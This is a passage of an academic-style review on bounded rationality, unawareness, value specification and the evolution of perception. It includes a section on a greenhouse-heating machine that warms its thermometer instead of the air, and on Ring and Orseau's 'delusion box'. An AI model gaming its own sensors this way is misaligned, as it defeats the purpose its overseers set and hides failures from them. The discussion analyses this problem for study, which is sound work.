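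*Complexity Aversion* (Gu and Chan, 2024) models an agent that subtracts a penalty from the expected utility of any act that requires it to distinguish more states. Suppose an investor chooses between a plan that pays 1, 3 or 4, depending on the state of the economy, and a plan that always pays 2. The three states are equally likely, so the first plan pays 2.67 on average. If the penalty for distinguishing the states is more than 0.67, she chooses the second plan. If she then learns that the economy is in the state where the first plan pays 3, she no longer needs to distinguish any states, so she switches to the first plan.

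This is adjustable weighting, because the investor draws finer distinctions when they become easier to draw. But the model faces the same objection as rational inattention, because she seems to need to know the average, 2.67, to tell that calculating it isn't worth the effort.

### States the agent has never thought of

The concertgoer could have divided her coarse state if she had thought about it. Sometimes, though, the agent's list of states doesn't include what is going to happen. *Rationality, decisions and large worlds* treats this as a separate kind of uncertainty from the concertgoer's, in which the agent can't say what a state would lead to.

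Economists and philosophers call the second condition unawareness. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson count an agent as aware of a possibility if it could factor that possibility into its decision without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. By this definition, someone who knows that cars rust but wouldn't think of rust when buying one is unaware of that possibility. Unawareness therefore includes some failures of attention as well as ignorance.

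Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, model how an agent's list of possible states grows. In their model, a state specifies the outcome of each available act. With two acts and two outcomes, there are four states. If the agent discovers a third outcome, there are nine. If it discovers a third act instead, there are eight, because each old state splits in two. One of their examples is Columbus, who presumably considered reaching India, turning back and sinking, but could not have considered finding a new continent.

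Bayes' rule can't tell an agent what to believe after such a discovery, because it only redistributes probability among states that the agent already had. Karni and Vierø's rule, reverse Bayesianism, is that the ratios between the old probabilities stay the same. If E and F are events the agent already knew about, and π₀ and π₁ are its probabilities before and after the discovery, then

π₁(E)/π₁(F) = π₀(E)/π₀(F)

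Suppose Columbus had assigned a probability of 60 per cent to reaching India, 30 per cent to turning back and 10 per cent to sinking. If he then thought of the possibility of reaching an unknown continent and gave it 20 per cent, the other probabilities would shrink to 48, 24 and 8 per cent. This is called reverse Bayesianism because ruling the continent out again, by Bayes' rule, would restore the original probabilities.

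Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about choice. The main ones are that a discovery changes neither the agent's taste for risk nor its preference between two acts that differ only in the old states. The theory doesn't determine whether the continent should get 20 per cent or 2. They answer that Bayesian theory doesn't explain where an agent's first probabilities come from either. The comparison is fair, but it still leaves a limited agent without the probability it most needs, since whether a new possibility deserves a closer look depends on how likely it is.

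The rule is also less obvious than it looks. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson (2024) imagines someone with a wrapped book who thinks it is either a novel or poems. If the reader then thinks of short stories, that seems to give no reason to change the odds between novels and poems. But suppose the book is thick, and the reader thinks a novel is four times as likely as poems because every poetry book that comes to mind is slim. If the reader then thinks of collected works of poetry, which can be thick, poems should now seem more likely relative to novels, even though the parcel hasn't changed.

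A defender of the rule can say that the reader has both thought of a new kind of book and realised that the thickness was weaker evidence than it seemed. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) generalises the rule along these lines by adding a step in which the agent also learns from the discovery. The original rule is the special case in which that step changes nothing. *Dynamic Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2020) likewise allows a discovery to reduce an agent's uncertainty, because it teaches the agent something about its own earlier unawareness, or to increase it, because the agent may not know what to make of the new idea. Who raises the possibility can also matter. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) studies a setting in which one party may strategically reveal possibilities to another, and applies the rule only to the cases that the newly aware party can't rule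 out.

Another worry is that an agent who has just discovered that its description of the world was incomplete should trust its old odds less. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, shows that a little doubt can overturn them. Suppose an agent is 99 per cent confident that two events are equally likely and 1 per cent confident that one is twice as likely as the other, and always acts on the single most probable view. A discovery then splits the favoured view into 100 equally probable versions, each with 0.99 per cent, while the rival view is not split and keeps its 1 per cent, so the agent switches to the rival. If the agent instead averaged over all the views, the discovery wouldn't change the odds at all.

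An agent may also expect surprises and set aside some probability for "something else". In Schipper's example, a person drawing balls from an urn expects red half the time, blue a quarter of the time and a new colour a quarter of the time. When she draws a green ball, she can divide the last quarter between green and colours still to come, without changing the probabilities of red and blue. Many philosophers object that nobody has a principled way to choose how much probability to set aside. De Canson thinks this is no reason to do without "something else", and holds that becoming aware of something always means dividing a possibility the agent already had. On this view, "something else" is a very coarse state, and an agent that relies on it has a worse form of the concertgoer's problem, because it knows almost nothing about what the state includes.

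### Unawareness and low probability

An agent that is unaware of a state differs from one that gives it a probability of zero, and Schipper's *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility* shows how to tell them apart. Suppose someone is buying a firm that might later face a lawsuit costing 100. Under the first contract, the buyer pays for the lawsuit. Under the second, the seller pays. Under the third, the seller pays, but the buyer owes the seller 10 if there is no lawsuit.

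| Buyer's belief about the lawsuit | Expected cost of contract 1 | Contract 2 | Contract 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 per cent likely | 1 | 0 | 9.9 |
| Certain | 100 | 0 | 0 |

No probability of a lawsuit makes all three contracts equally good, but a buyer who has missed the clauses about lawsuits will see no difference between them. Schipper proves that, in general, agents are unaware of an event exactly when their choices treat both the event and its opposite as making no difference. Schipper acknowledges that this test is limited because reading the contracts carefully enough to compare them may make the buyer aware of the lawsuit.

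The distinction matters for attention because an agent can respond to the stakes only in states it has thought of. If the lawsuit would cost 10,000, the buyer who thinks it 1 per cent likely should pay up to 100 to avoid the risk, and may hire a lawyer to investigate. The unaware buyer does nothing, however large the sum. The farmer who ignored her olives would have started watching them if they had become valuable enough, but a farmer who has never heard of olive blight can't decide whether to look for it. Rational inattention assumes that agents know all the states and their probabilities in advance, so it can explain why people ignore things but not why some things never occur to them.

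### What an agent's values are about

So far each state has simply had a value, but a limited agent can't store a value for every state, just as it can't store an action for every possible input. Pollock concludes in *Evaluative Cognition* that agents value partial descriptions, such as having a bowl of ice cream. They can add up the values of separate features and store an extra entry for a combination only when the sum is wrong, as it is for ice cream straight after a dill pickle. Ranking the features by preference wouldn't be enough, because ranks can't be added.

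If an agent stores values by feature, its choices depend on which features it has in mind. *Salient Preference Dynamics*, by Hyland, Kraus and Wooldridge, gives the example of a student who prefers medicine to computer science when salary and difficulty get equal weight, but prefers computer science when difficulty gets four times the weight of salary. The student values each salary and each level of difficulty the same in both cases.

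This leaves open what the features describe. An agent's values could apply to its percepts, to the variables in its model of the world, or to the world itself. Icard lists several things that utility can measure, from internal sensations such as pleasure to how good an action is in absolute terms.

Suppose a machine has to keep the plants in a greenhouse from freezing. If it values percepts, it might give 10 to any thermometer reading above 5 degrees. Running the heater uses fuel, which subtracts 3 and leaves 7. Wrapping the thermometer in a warm cloth subtracts only 1 and leaves 9, so the machine wraps the thermometer and the plants freeze.

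In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau made this argument in general form. They imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent replace its sensory input with anything it likes. They argued that agents would use the box if they maximised reward, pursued a goal defined by their observations, or tried to predict their observations well. An agent that seeks knowledge would not use it, because it would learn nothing about the world from the box, but such an agent would have no particular interest in keeping plants alive. Their agents have unlimited computing power. A limited agent might never discover how to replace its input, or might find that harder than doing the job, as the machine would if the cloth cost 4.

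The greenhouse example has the same structure as the concert example. A reading above 5 degrees is a coarse state because it does not distinguish a warm greenhouse, worth 10, from a cold greenhouse with a warm thermometer, worth 0. Valuing the reading at 10 is nearly right as long as thermometers are rarely wrong, but the cloth makes a misleading reading more likely.

Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that an agent should instead compute utility from its model of the world. If the model includes both the thermometer and the air, the machine will predict that the cloth warms only the thermometer, so using the cloth is worth −1 and running the heater is still worth 7. But if the model doesn't distinguish warm air from a warm thermometer, the machine will still wrap the thermometer.

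Values defined over a model can become ambiguous when the model changes. Suppose the machine's first model has a single variable for the temperature of the greenhouse, and the machine assigns a value of 10 to any temperature above 5 degrees. It then discovers that the air is 20 degrees near the roof and 0 near the floor. If it now uses the average, 10 degrees, the greenhouse counts as warm enough, but if it uses the lowest temperature, the plants are in danger. Its old values don't determine which to use, because the old model didn't distinguish between them.

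Peter de Blanc studied this problem in 2011 for agents whose models have a finite number of states. He suggested finding the map between the old and new states that makes the two models behave as similarly as possible, then giving each new state the value of the old state, or mixture of old states, it corresponds to. This gives a definite answer in many cases, but not always a good one. If the thermometer hangs near the roof, the temperature there behaves most like the old variable, so the machine would keep the air near the roof warm while the plants on the floor froze. Matching behaviour preserves what a variable was good for predicting, which may not be why it was valuable. If the machine's model also has a variable for the health of the plants, it would do better to value temperatures by their effect on the plants. That doesn't help with things the machine values for their own sake.

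John Wentworth argued in 2020 that human values have the same problem. People care about things they infer but don't observe directly, such as whether a friend is happy. These things are variables in people's own models, and they may not correspond to anything in the world or in another agent's model.

In 2025 Wentworth and David Lorell proved that translation is possible under certain conditions. Suppose two agents make the same predictions about what they will observe. The first has a variable whose value it could work out from either of two separate parts of the world, and the second has a variable that accounts for every connection between those parts. Then the second agent's variable must determine the first agent's. Otherwise, the remaining uncertainty about the first variable would affect both parts, leaving a connection between them that the second variable didn't explain.

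In a greenhouse with well-mixed air, the temperature meets the first condition because a thermometer near the roof and one near the floor both reveal it. The temperature doesn't meet this condition when there is frost on the floor, which is the situation that led to the machine's problem. The theorem also assumes that the two models make the same predictions, but an agent often changes its model because the new one predicts better.

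Translation is still needed if the machine values the real temperature, whatever its model says, because something has to connect the word "temperature" in the model to one property of the world. Defining the word as whatever normally causes the readings doesn't pick out one property, since the heater, the air and the liquid in the thermometer all cause them. Wentworth and Lorell's first condition helps separate the air from the liquid, because the level of the liquid affects only one thermometer, while the temperature of the air also shows up in a second thermometer and on the leaves.

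An outside observer can check whether the plants are alive, and Icard notes that the utilities used to judge an agent need not be the agent's own. The machine, however, has to compute values from its model, even if it values the state of the world itself. If it values the greenhouse being warm, a model that wrongly shows a warm greenhouse misleads it, so it has a reason to check, whereas the same model would give it everything it values if it valued only its variable for temperature.

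## Evolutionary models: whether perception tracks the world or its payoffs

The designers of the greenhouse machine can decide whether its percepts stand for temperatures or only for how well things are going. Natural selection shapes animals' percepts, favouring whatever helps the animals survive and reproduce. Many vision scientists have assumed that accurate percepts help most. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues argue that selection instead favours percepts of payoffs, which can be very unlike the world.

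They call this the interface theory of perception and compare percepts to the icons on a computer desktop. Two files can appear in the same folder even though the computer stores them in different places, and the folder is useful because it hides this. In *Exploring the interface theory of perception*, Hoffman, Singh and Prakash give the example of the male jewel beetle, which tries to mate with dimpled, glossy brown beer bottles until it dies. Its way of recognising females works only where most things that look like this are females. The theory goes much further than this example and holds that space, time and physical objects are themselves parts of the human interface.

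### The Fitness-Beats-Truth theorem

In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, Prakash, Stephens and colleagues compare two strategies for choosing between things an animal senses. Animals using either strategy have the same senses, and they know how likely each state of the world is, how likely it is to cause each sensation, and what it is worth to them.

- An animal with the "Truth" strategy finds the single likeliest state behind each sensation. It then chooses the sensation whose likeliest state is worth most.
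- An animal with the "Fitness-only" strategy averages the worth of all the states that could be behind each sensation, weighted by their probabilities. It then chooses the sensation with the highest average.

The numerical example has three foods and two sensations, which we can picture as a sweet smell and a sour one. Food B smells sweet three times in four, and each of the other two smells sweet one time in four.

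| Food | Worth | Probability beforehand | Probability if it smells sweet | Probability if it smells sour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1/7 | 1/13 | 1/5 |
| B | 4 | 3/7 | 9/13 | 1/5 |
| C | 3 | 3/7 | 3/13 | 3/5 |

Sweet food is most likely to be B, and sour food is most likely to be C. B is worth more than C, so the Truth animal chooses the sweet food, which is worth 5 on average. The Fitness-only animal chooses the sour food, which is worth 6.6 on average because it has a one-in-five chance of being A.

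In the theorem, two animals take turns choosing territories. The Fitness-only animal by definition chooses the territory with the highest expected payoff, so its first choice never has a lower expected payoff than the Truth animal's. If their first choices differ, Fitness-only does strictly better against opponents of either kind, and in a very large population it eventually drives Truth to extinction. According to the theorem, if payoffs and prior probabilities are picked at random, the chance of this is at least (n − 3)/(n − 1), where n is the number of possible sensations. That minimum is 50 per cent for 5 sensations and 98 per cent for 101.

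This fraction is less secure than the rest of the result. In their 2017 manuscript, Prakash and colleagues derive it by counting pairs of sensations as if the two animals' favourites were unrelated. But the favourites are related, because the most likely state also has the largest weight in the average. If each sensation could come from only one state, the two animals would always make the same choice, however many sensations there were.

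### What the "truth" strategy throws away

The main objection is that the Fitness-only animal knows as much about the world as the Truth animal. To work out that sour food is worth 6.6, it needs the probability of each food given the smell. The Truth animal calculates the same probabilities but then ignores all except the largest. An animal that perceived the world as accurately as its senses allowed, kept track of its uncertainty and maximised its expected payoff would also choose the sour food. Like the Fitness-only animal, it would be the ideal agent of expected utility theory. The theorem therefore shows that treating the most likely state as certain can be a mistake, but not that perceiving payoffs is better than perceiving states.

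Prakash and colleagues have reasons for defining Truth as choosing the likeliest state of the world. That choice gives the best chance of being exactly right, and models of vision often work this way. In the abstract of the published version, *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021), they state the result conditionally: if perception is inference about the state of the world, then an animal does better by maximising expected payoff without estimating the true state. The winning strategy depends on the probabilities of world states, so its success does not support the conclusion of Hoffman's group that perception is not inference about the world.

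The brain can take uncertainty into account even though people see one definite scene. A ventriloquist's audience, for example, hears the voice in one place, but that place depends on how uncertain sight and hearing each are.

Keeping the probabilities also helps when payoffs change. Suppose food A goes bad and is now worth nothing. An animal that has kept the probabilities can work out that sweet food is now worth about 3.5 and sour food 2.6, and switch to sweet food at once. An animal that had kept only the old average payoffs, 5 for sweet and 6.6 for sour, would go on choosing sour food until it learned the new averages from experience.

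The psychologist John Hummel similarly objected that an animal with accurate percepts would win if the best quantity of a resource changed from one day to the next. Hoffman, Singh and Prakash reply that interface strategies could adapt just as quickly. This is true of Fitness-only as the theorem defines it, because the animal knows the new payoffs and can apply them to the probabilities. It is much less plausible for an animal whose percepts contain only payoffs, because it would have to relearn what each sensation is worth.

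### Payoffs that rise and then fall

Hoffman's group also ran simulations, which support the interface theory better than the theorem does because the simulated animals have very few percepts. In the set-up described in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022), a resource comes in quantities from 1 to 11, and the animal sees each quantity as either red or green. In one example, the quantities are worth 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2 and 0, so a middling amount is best.

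Suppose all quantities are equally common. An animal that sees 1 to 5 as red and 6 to 11 as green can tell small amounts from large ones. Green items are worth 11 to it on average and red ones 9.2, so the colours hardly help. An animal that sees 4 to 8 as green and everything else as red gets 17.6 on average from green items and only 4 from red ones, so it does much better, although it can't tell the smallest amount from the largest.

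If worth always rose with quantity, perceiving one wouldn't conflict with perceiving the other, because a percept of how good something is would also show how much of it there is. Prakash and colleagues argue that payoffs which rise and then fall are common in nature. For example, an animal can die of thirst from too little water or drown in too much. They add that a randomly chosen payoff function is very unlikely to rise throughout. If ten quantities all differ in worth, only one of about 3.6 million possible rankings does. The water example is the better argument, since payoffs in nature aren't random.

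The advantage of seeing payoffs depends on the shortage of colours. With a third colour, an animal could see 1 to 3 as red, 4 to 8 as green and 9 to 11 as blue. It would pick out the same valuable quantities and still keep all the quantities in order. Hummel proposed a similar scheme, and Hoffman, Singh and Prakash reply that moving the boundaries this way already gives up some truth, since bands of equal width give the most accurate estimate of quantity. That is right if "veridical" means as accurate as possible, but in the simulations any map that keeps the quantities in order counts as veridical. With 11 colours, the conflict between seeing truth and seeing payoffs disappears. Dalla Riva shows in *Between Interface and Truth* (2026) that an animal with one goal and enough percepts does no worse by telling every state apart than by merging the states that are worth the same.

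Even with one goal, an animal may need to know more than how good its situation is. The vision scientist Barton Anderson argued in 2015 that Hoffman's group had considered only adaptation over evolutionary time, and not how animals adjust within their lifetimes. An animal that is too hot may be as badly off as one that is too cold, but it needs shade rather than sun. If both conditions produce the same percept, as on the dial that shows only "safe" and "unsafe", the animal can tell that something is wrong but not whether to seek shade or sun. It could try the shade to see whether that helps, but if it were already too cold, it would lose more heat.

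The simulated animals avoid this problem because they can only choose which item to take, but the condition for safely merging states implies that animals that can act in several ways do face it. Worden (2024) makes a related argument about vision in *Three-Dimensional Spatial Cognition*. A simple short cut may be enough to choose a territory, but moving limbs, grasping objects and noticing what is moving all depend on perceiving where things are. A distorted picture of space that helped with one of these tasks would probably make the others harder. Worden concludes that for vision "fitness needs truth". This is convincing for the layout of nearby space but less so for categories such as "mate", where the beetle's short cut usually works.

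### One perceptual system for many goals

The earlier simulations gave each animal a single goal. Berke and colleagues asked what happens when an animal must use the same percepts for several goals. In their example, a frog's eggs need moderately salty water, but its best food is in fresh water. If the frog perceives only whether water suits its eggs, it can't tell fresh water from very salty water when it is hungry.

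Each of Berke and colleagues' simulations starts with 1,000 animals, which have random maps from the 11 quantities to the two colours. In every generation, each animal makes 100 choices from sets of 2 to 11 items. The payoffs for each choice come from one function in a fixed collection, all of which rise over some quantities and fall over others. The animal knows which function applies and takes an item of whichever colour is worth more under it, but it can't change its map. Animals with higher total payoffs tend to have more offspring, which inherit the map with occasional mutations. Berke and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each size of collection, and recorded how often the most common map at the end kept the quantities in order.

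| Payoff functions in the collection | Simulations in which the commonest map kept the order |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | more than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

Only about 1 per cent of all possible maps keep the order, so the starting populations did not favour this result.

An animal doesn't need hundreds of goals for its perceptual map to keep the order, because many of the randomly drawn payoff functions were nearly the same. In further simulations with two goals, the most common map kept the order about 10 per cent of the time when the payoff functions were almost identical, 91 per cent when they overlapped by half, and 100 per cent when they overlapped by about a tenth.

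This is probably because neighbouring quantities have similar payoffs under almost any goal, whereas quantities as far apart as 3 and 9 have similar payoffs under only some. An animal that must use one map for many goals therefore loses least by merging neighbours. This depends on payoffs changing gradually with quantity. Berke and colleagues expect no map to have an advantage if neighbouring quantities have unrelated payoffs.

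The winning maps are also only roughly accurate. With 2,000 functions, 82 per cent of the animals had maps that gave the lowest five or six quantities one colour and the rest the other. Such an animal can tell a small amount from a large one, but not 1 from 5. The simulations are good evidence that varied goals favour percepts organised by quantity over those organised by any one payoff, but they don't show that animals see the world in detail.

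Hoffman, Singh and Prakash had already considered animals with many goals. An animal could have a separate representation for each goal, each closely fitted to its goal, but this would require enormous resources. Or it could have one representation for all its goals, which would require fewer resources but fit each goal less well. They think evolution probably leads to something in between, with each representation serving a group of similar goals, and that separate senses such as vision and hearing may have arisen this way.

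Berke and colleagues answer that a stick doesn't look different when a person stops wanting to burn it and starts wanting to fight with it. Like Fodor, they hold that perception is largely closed to the rest of the mind. They point out that one line in the Müller-Lyer illusion still looks longer than the other even after people measure both. The illusion is strong evidence that knowledge doesn't change how things look, but less direct evidence about goals. They also cite studies of a reported effect in which hills look steeper to people wearing heavy backpacks. The effect vanished when the experimenters gave people another explanation for the backpack, which suggests that people had been guessing what the experimenters wanted. Berke and colleagues accept that the question is controversial and make their conclusion conditional on perception being closed to goals.

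The two groups agree that payoffs determine which percepts evolve. Hoffman, Singh and Prakash hold that human percepts are broadly useful because they suit many payoffs, not because they are true. In the simulations, however, the map that suits many payoffs is usually one that preserves the world's order. Neither group's models can test the claim that space and time belong only to the interface, because the modeler decides beforehand what states the world has.

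### Which distinctions the goals require

Someone with several goals can need more percepts than someone with one. Suppose sticks are either dry or damp and either heavy or light, which makes four kinds. Someone who only wants to burn sticks needs to know which are dry, so two percepts are enough. Someone who only wants to fight with them needs to know which are heavy, which also takes two percepts, but different ones. A person with both goals needs all four, because any two kinds differ in dryness, weight or both, and merging them would cause mistakes with at least one goal.

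With only two percepts, this person could judge at most 75 per cent of sticks correctly, averaged over the two goals. With three they could reach 87.5 per cent, and with four they would make no mistakes. A third goal need not require more percepts, because the number needed depends on which states the person must tell apart to meet their goals. For example, if they also wanted sticks that were either dry and light or damp and heavy, the same four percepts would be enough.

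Dalla Riva turns this into a general theorem. The world has a finite number of states, each state always produces the same percept, and the map from states to percepts is the same for every goal. Goals come up with fixed probabilities, and the animal may respond to its percepts differently for each one. Its score depends on how accurately it can estimate what the state is worth under the current goal, measured by the average squared error. The distance between two states is

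D(s₁, s₂) = E[(u(s₁) − u(s₂))²]

where u(s) is the worth of state s under a goal, and E averages over the goals. Dalla Riva proves that the animal can estimate worth without error exactly when it merges only states whose distance is zero. It therefore needs at least one percept for each group of states that its goals never distinguish. He calls such perception "ecologically veridical", because it keeps every distinction that matters to some goal and may drop all the others.

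When the animal has too few percepts, the best map depends on how often each goal comes up. Suppose the four kinds of stick are equally common, each is worth 1 or 0 for each goal, and the person has three percepts. If both goals are equally frequent, merging two kinds that differ only in weight or only in dryness adds an error of 0.0625. If the person wants to burn sticks nine times out of ten, the error is 0.0125 for merging two kinds that differ only in weight and 0.1125 for two that differ only in dryness, so the person should merge two that differ in weight. Even a fixed perceptual system that serves several goals should therefore favour the distinctions that matter most often or have the highest stakes.

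The theorem may require more distinctions than an animal needs. Its criterion is how accurately the animal estimates worth, but an animal only has to choose well. If two kinds of dry stick are worth 10 and 11 and every other option is worth less than 5, someone choosing between a dry stick and something else can treat the two kinds as the same without making a worse choice.

A population may also fail to evolve the best map. Dalla Riva proves that a very large population settles around the best map that mutations can reach, but the proof requires that an animal's fitness not depend on which maps the others have. It also requires that, among the groups of maps that mutations can reach but not leave, one grow faster than the rest.

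His simulations suggest that animals have trouble keeping distinctions that make little difference to their goals. With 11 states and 11 percepts, about 63 per cent of animals came to tell every state apart when the goals separated all the states clearly. The figure was about 17 per cent under a less even set of goals, and close to zero under four others. Yet average errors were low in every case, because the animals mostly merged states that were worth nearly the same. An animal's success is therefore weak evidence that it perceives accurately.

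### When less information pays

An animal that perceives less of the world can do better than one that perceives more. Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues (2026, *When Does Less Information Pay?*) study this in a world with four equally likely states, labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11. The agent must report the first digit, the second digit, or whether the two digits differ, and its score is the proportion of correct answers. There are only 15 ways to group four states, so they could check every case.

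Suppose the task is to report the first digit. An agent that merges 00 with 01, and 10 with 11, has 1 bit of information about the state and is always right. An agent that merges only 00 with 10 has 1.5 bits on average but is right only 75 per cent of the time, because 00 and 10 need different answers.

The agent with less information wins because it keeps a different distinction, not because it keeps fewer. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues also compared every pair of groupings on the three tasks in which one makes all of the other's distinctions plus some more. The finer grouping allowed a higher score in 90 of the 135 comparisons and an equal score in the other 45.

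Perceiving less can also be better because information uses resources, as in rational inattention. An agent that can't tell the states apart is right half the time on each task. One that can only tell state 11 from the others gets about 0.81 bits of information and is right 75 per cent of the time. If each bit subtracts more than about 0.31 from the score, the agent that perceives nothing does better overall. Resource use can therefore favour dropping distinctions even if the remaining percepts are accurate.

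It can be hard to tell which information is useless. The philosopher Manolo Martínez published counterexamples to the interface theory in 2019, and Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues associate his work with information that is useful only when an agent combines several signals. Suppose a berry is ripe when red on one kind of bush and when green on another. If the two kinds of bush are equally common and each bears as many red berries as green, neither the colour nor the bush alone helps predict whether a berry is ripe, but together they show whether it is. A perceptual system that kept only signals that predicted payoffs by themselves would discard both.

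These results come from a very small world without noise, learning or reproduction, so they show what is possible, but not how often it happens in nature.

### Where value should have its effect

An agent that can tell all four states apart still has to change what it does when its task changes. If it keeps reporting the first digit when the task is to report the second, it is right only half the time. It can correct this completely by using its percepts differently, but an agent that perceives only the first digit can't, because its percepts don't reveal the second.

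When perception is fixed and goals vary, the current goal should mainly affect which percepts guide action, after perception has taken place. The agents in Berke and colleagues' simulations see the same colours whatever they want, but the goal determines which colour they choose. Value still affects the fixed map through the long-run mixture of goals, but the more varied the goals are, the less any one of them should shape it. Perception therefore has a fixed weighting suited to the whole range of goals, while later selection adjusts its weighting to the current one.

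Berke and colleagues allow that goals can direct attention to some properties of an object more than others, even if goals can't otherwise change how the object looks. Hoffman, Singh and Prakash also think that attention determines which parts of a scene people see in fine detail. For example, a person can check a stick for damp bark if they want to burn it, or check its thickness if they want to fight with it. The more freely an animal can adjust its perception in this way, the fewer goals its perception has to serve at any one time, and the more distinctions it can safely leave out.

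## Models in which noise or attention changes the value of an option

Even an animal that perceives the world well enough for its goals may judge the value of its options imprecisely. Woodford (2019) proposes in *Modeling Imprecision in Perception, Valuation and Choice* that economists model valuation the way psychologists model judgements of length, weight and brightness. These models have two stages. In encoding, the nervous system produces an internal signal that depends on the stimulus but also varies at random. In decoding, the brain infers the stimulus from the signal.

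In one classic experiment, a listener had to report whether some static contained a faint tone. When the experimenters paid more for detecting a tone, the listener reported tones more often, whether or not a tone was there. The results closely fit a model in which the signals stayed equally informative but the listener needed a weaker signal to report a tone, so the reward seems to have changed the decoding but not the encoding.

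Expectations affect decoding as well. Harold Hollingworth reported in 1909 that people who reproduce a series of arm movements make the short ones too long and the long ones too short. One participant overestimated a 70-millimetre movement when the other movements in the session were longer, and underestimated it when they were shorter.

### Why noisy values shrink towards the average

Woodford (2025), in *Noisy Cognition and Response Biases*, derives this pattern from a simple model. Suppose the worth X of the options an agent meets follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and encoding adds noise with variance ν². The most accurate estimate is a weighted average of the signal and μ. If the agent evaluates an option worth X many times, its average estimate is

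μ + β(X − μ), where β = σ²/(σ² + ν²)

Let μ be 10, and let σ² and ν² both be 4, so that β is 0.5. The agent then values an option worth 14 at 12 on average, and an option worth 6 at 8. Its estimates vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1. If someone offers it the better option for 13, it will refuse about 84 per cent of the time, even though the option is worth 14.

The agent still makes the best use of its signals. Options worth about 10 are common, so a signal of 14 is more likely to come from an option worth less than 14 than from one worth more. The options that the agent values at 12 are worth 12 on average. If it valued each option at exactly the signal it received, its average squared error would double from 2 to 4.

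β is the same quantity as the farmer's attention to a field, the share of her uncertainty that she removes. Less attention therefore pulls valuations towards the average. If attention falls to 0.25, the agent values the option worth 14 at 11, and if it falls to zero, the agent values everything at 10.

This shrinkage doesn't change the average order of the options when the agent attends to them equally, but it can when attention is unequal. An option worth 14 that gets attention of 0.25 has an average valuation of 11, while one worth 12 that gets attention of 0.75 has an average valuation of 11.5, so the agent will choose the worse option more often than not. Less attention raises the average valuation of an option that is worse than average. An option worth 6 that gets attention of only 0.25 has an average valuation of 9.

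### Risk aversion from noisy numbers

Noise can also make an agent look averse to risk. In an experiment that Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee published in 1951, one participant could pay 5 cents for an even chance of winning a larger sum. The bet was fair if the prize was 10 cents, but he did not accept it half the time until the prize reached about 10.7 cents.

The usual explanation of risk aversion is that extra money is worth less to people who already have more. Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that this explanation has absurd consequences when the sums are small. If the participant felt the same way about this bet at every level of wealth, an extra cent would have to lose at least 12 per cent of its value to him for every 10.7 cents he gained. Once he was ten dollars richer, an extra cent would be worth less than a hundred-thousandth of its original value to him.

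Khaw, Li and Woodford attribute the caution to noise instead. They assume the brain encodes amounts on a logarithmic scale, so that 100 and 110 are as hard to tell apart as 10 and 11. The signal for an amount x is log x plus noise with variance ν², and the agent expects the logarithms of the amounts it encounters to have variance σ². Its average estimate is then proportional to x^β, with β defined as before.

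Suppose the agent can have an amount C for certain or an even chance of X. It wants as much money as possible on average, so it gambles if it estimates X to be more than twice C. It does this half the time when

X/C = 2^(1/β)

If β is 0.5, estimates grow with the square root of the amount. A prize of 40 then seems only twice as large as 10, and the agent is indifferent between the gamble and a certain 10. The participant's 10.7 cents would correspond to a β of about 0.91.

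This agent cares only about the average amount it wins, but an economist watching its choices would conclude that it values each additional dollar less than the last. The formula depends only on the ratio of X to C, so the agent is cautious about tiny sums without being absurdly cautious about large ones. The model also predicts that people who choose more erratically will be more cautious, other things being equal. Woodford reports that a single level of noise accounts for both the participant's caution and the randomness of his choices.

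However, the formula assumes that the agent expects prizes and certain amounts to come from the same range. If the agent had learned that prizes are usually about twice the certain amount, its estimates would shift towards that ratio and it would accept a fair bet half the time. If it expected still larger prizes, it would appear to prefer risk. Noise therefore explains caution only when combined with an assumption about what people expect.

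### Efficient coding and the needle on a meter

So far the amount of noise has been fixed. According to the theory of efficient coding, the nervous system puts its limited precision where it is most useful. Woodford (2012), in *Inattentive Valuation and Reference-Dependent Choice*, applies this theory to value by assuming that people perceive their options as accurately on average as their capacity allows, given the environment they have adapted to.

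The economist Arthur Robson gave an evolutionary account in 2001. *Risk Perception* (Netzer, Robson and colleagues, 2024) explains it by comparing the agent to an engineer reading a shaky needle on a meter. The needle can move only so far, so if it moves further per unit of value in one range, readings there are more precise but less of the dial is left for everything else.

Suppose an animal chooses between two foods at a time. Eight foods in ten are worth between 40 and 60, one in ten between 0 and 40, and one in ten between 60 and 100, with values spread evenly within each range. The animal reads each food's value on a dial with only ten divisions, and it picks at random when both foods fall in the same division.

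| Divisions for 0–40, 40–60 and 60–100 | How often two foods look the same | Average loss per choice |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 2 and 4 (evenly spaced) | 32.5% | 0.54 |
| 1, 8 and 1 | 10% | 0.17 |
| 2, 6 and 2 | 11.7% | 0.09 |

The animal makes the fewest mistakes if every division covers an equal share of the foods it meets. But it loses less if it gives rare foods a little more of the dial, because confusing a food worth 61 with one worth 99 is much worse than confusing 49 with 51. On both dials, the needle moves furthest per unit of worth in the typical range, so its position, plotted against worth, forms an S-shaped curve.

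If utility is the position of such a needle, it depends on what used to be common as well as on what is good. On the last dial, an improvement from 45 to 55 moves the needle three divisions, while one from 80 to 90 moves it only half a division.

An uneven scale doesn't distort choices if the agent allows for it when decoding. Netzer and colleagues show that it can distort them if the agent treats several states as one, as in Savage's small worlds. For example, suppose the needle's position is the square root of worth, and a gamble pays 4 or 64 with equal probability. An agent that decodes the outcomes separately values the gamble at their average, 34. An agent that treats the gamble as having a single outcome averages the needle's positions, 2 and 8, and decodes the result, 5, as 25. More readings would not help, because the error comes from how the agent describes the gamble, not from noise.

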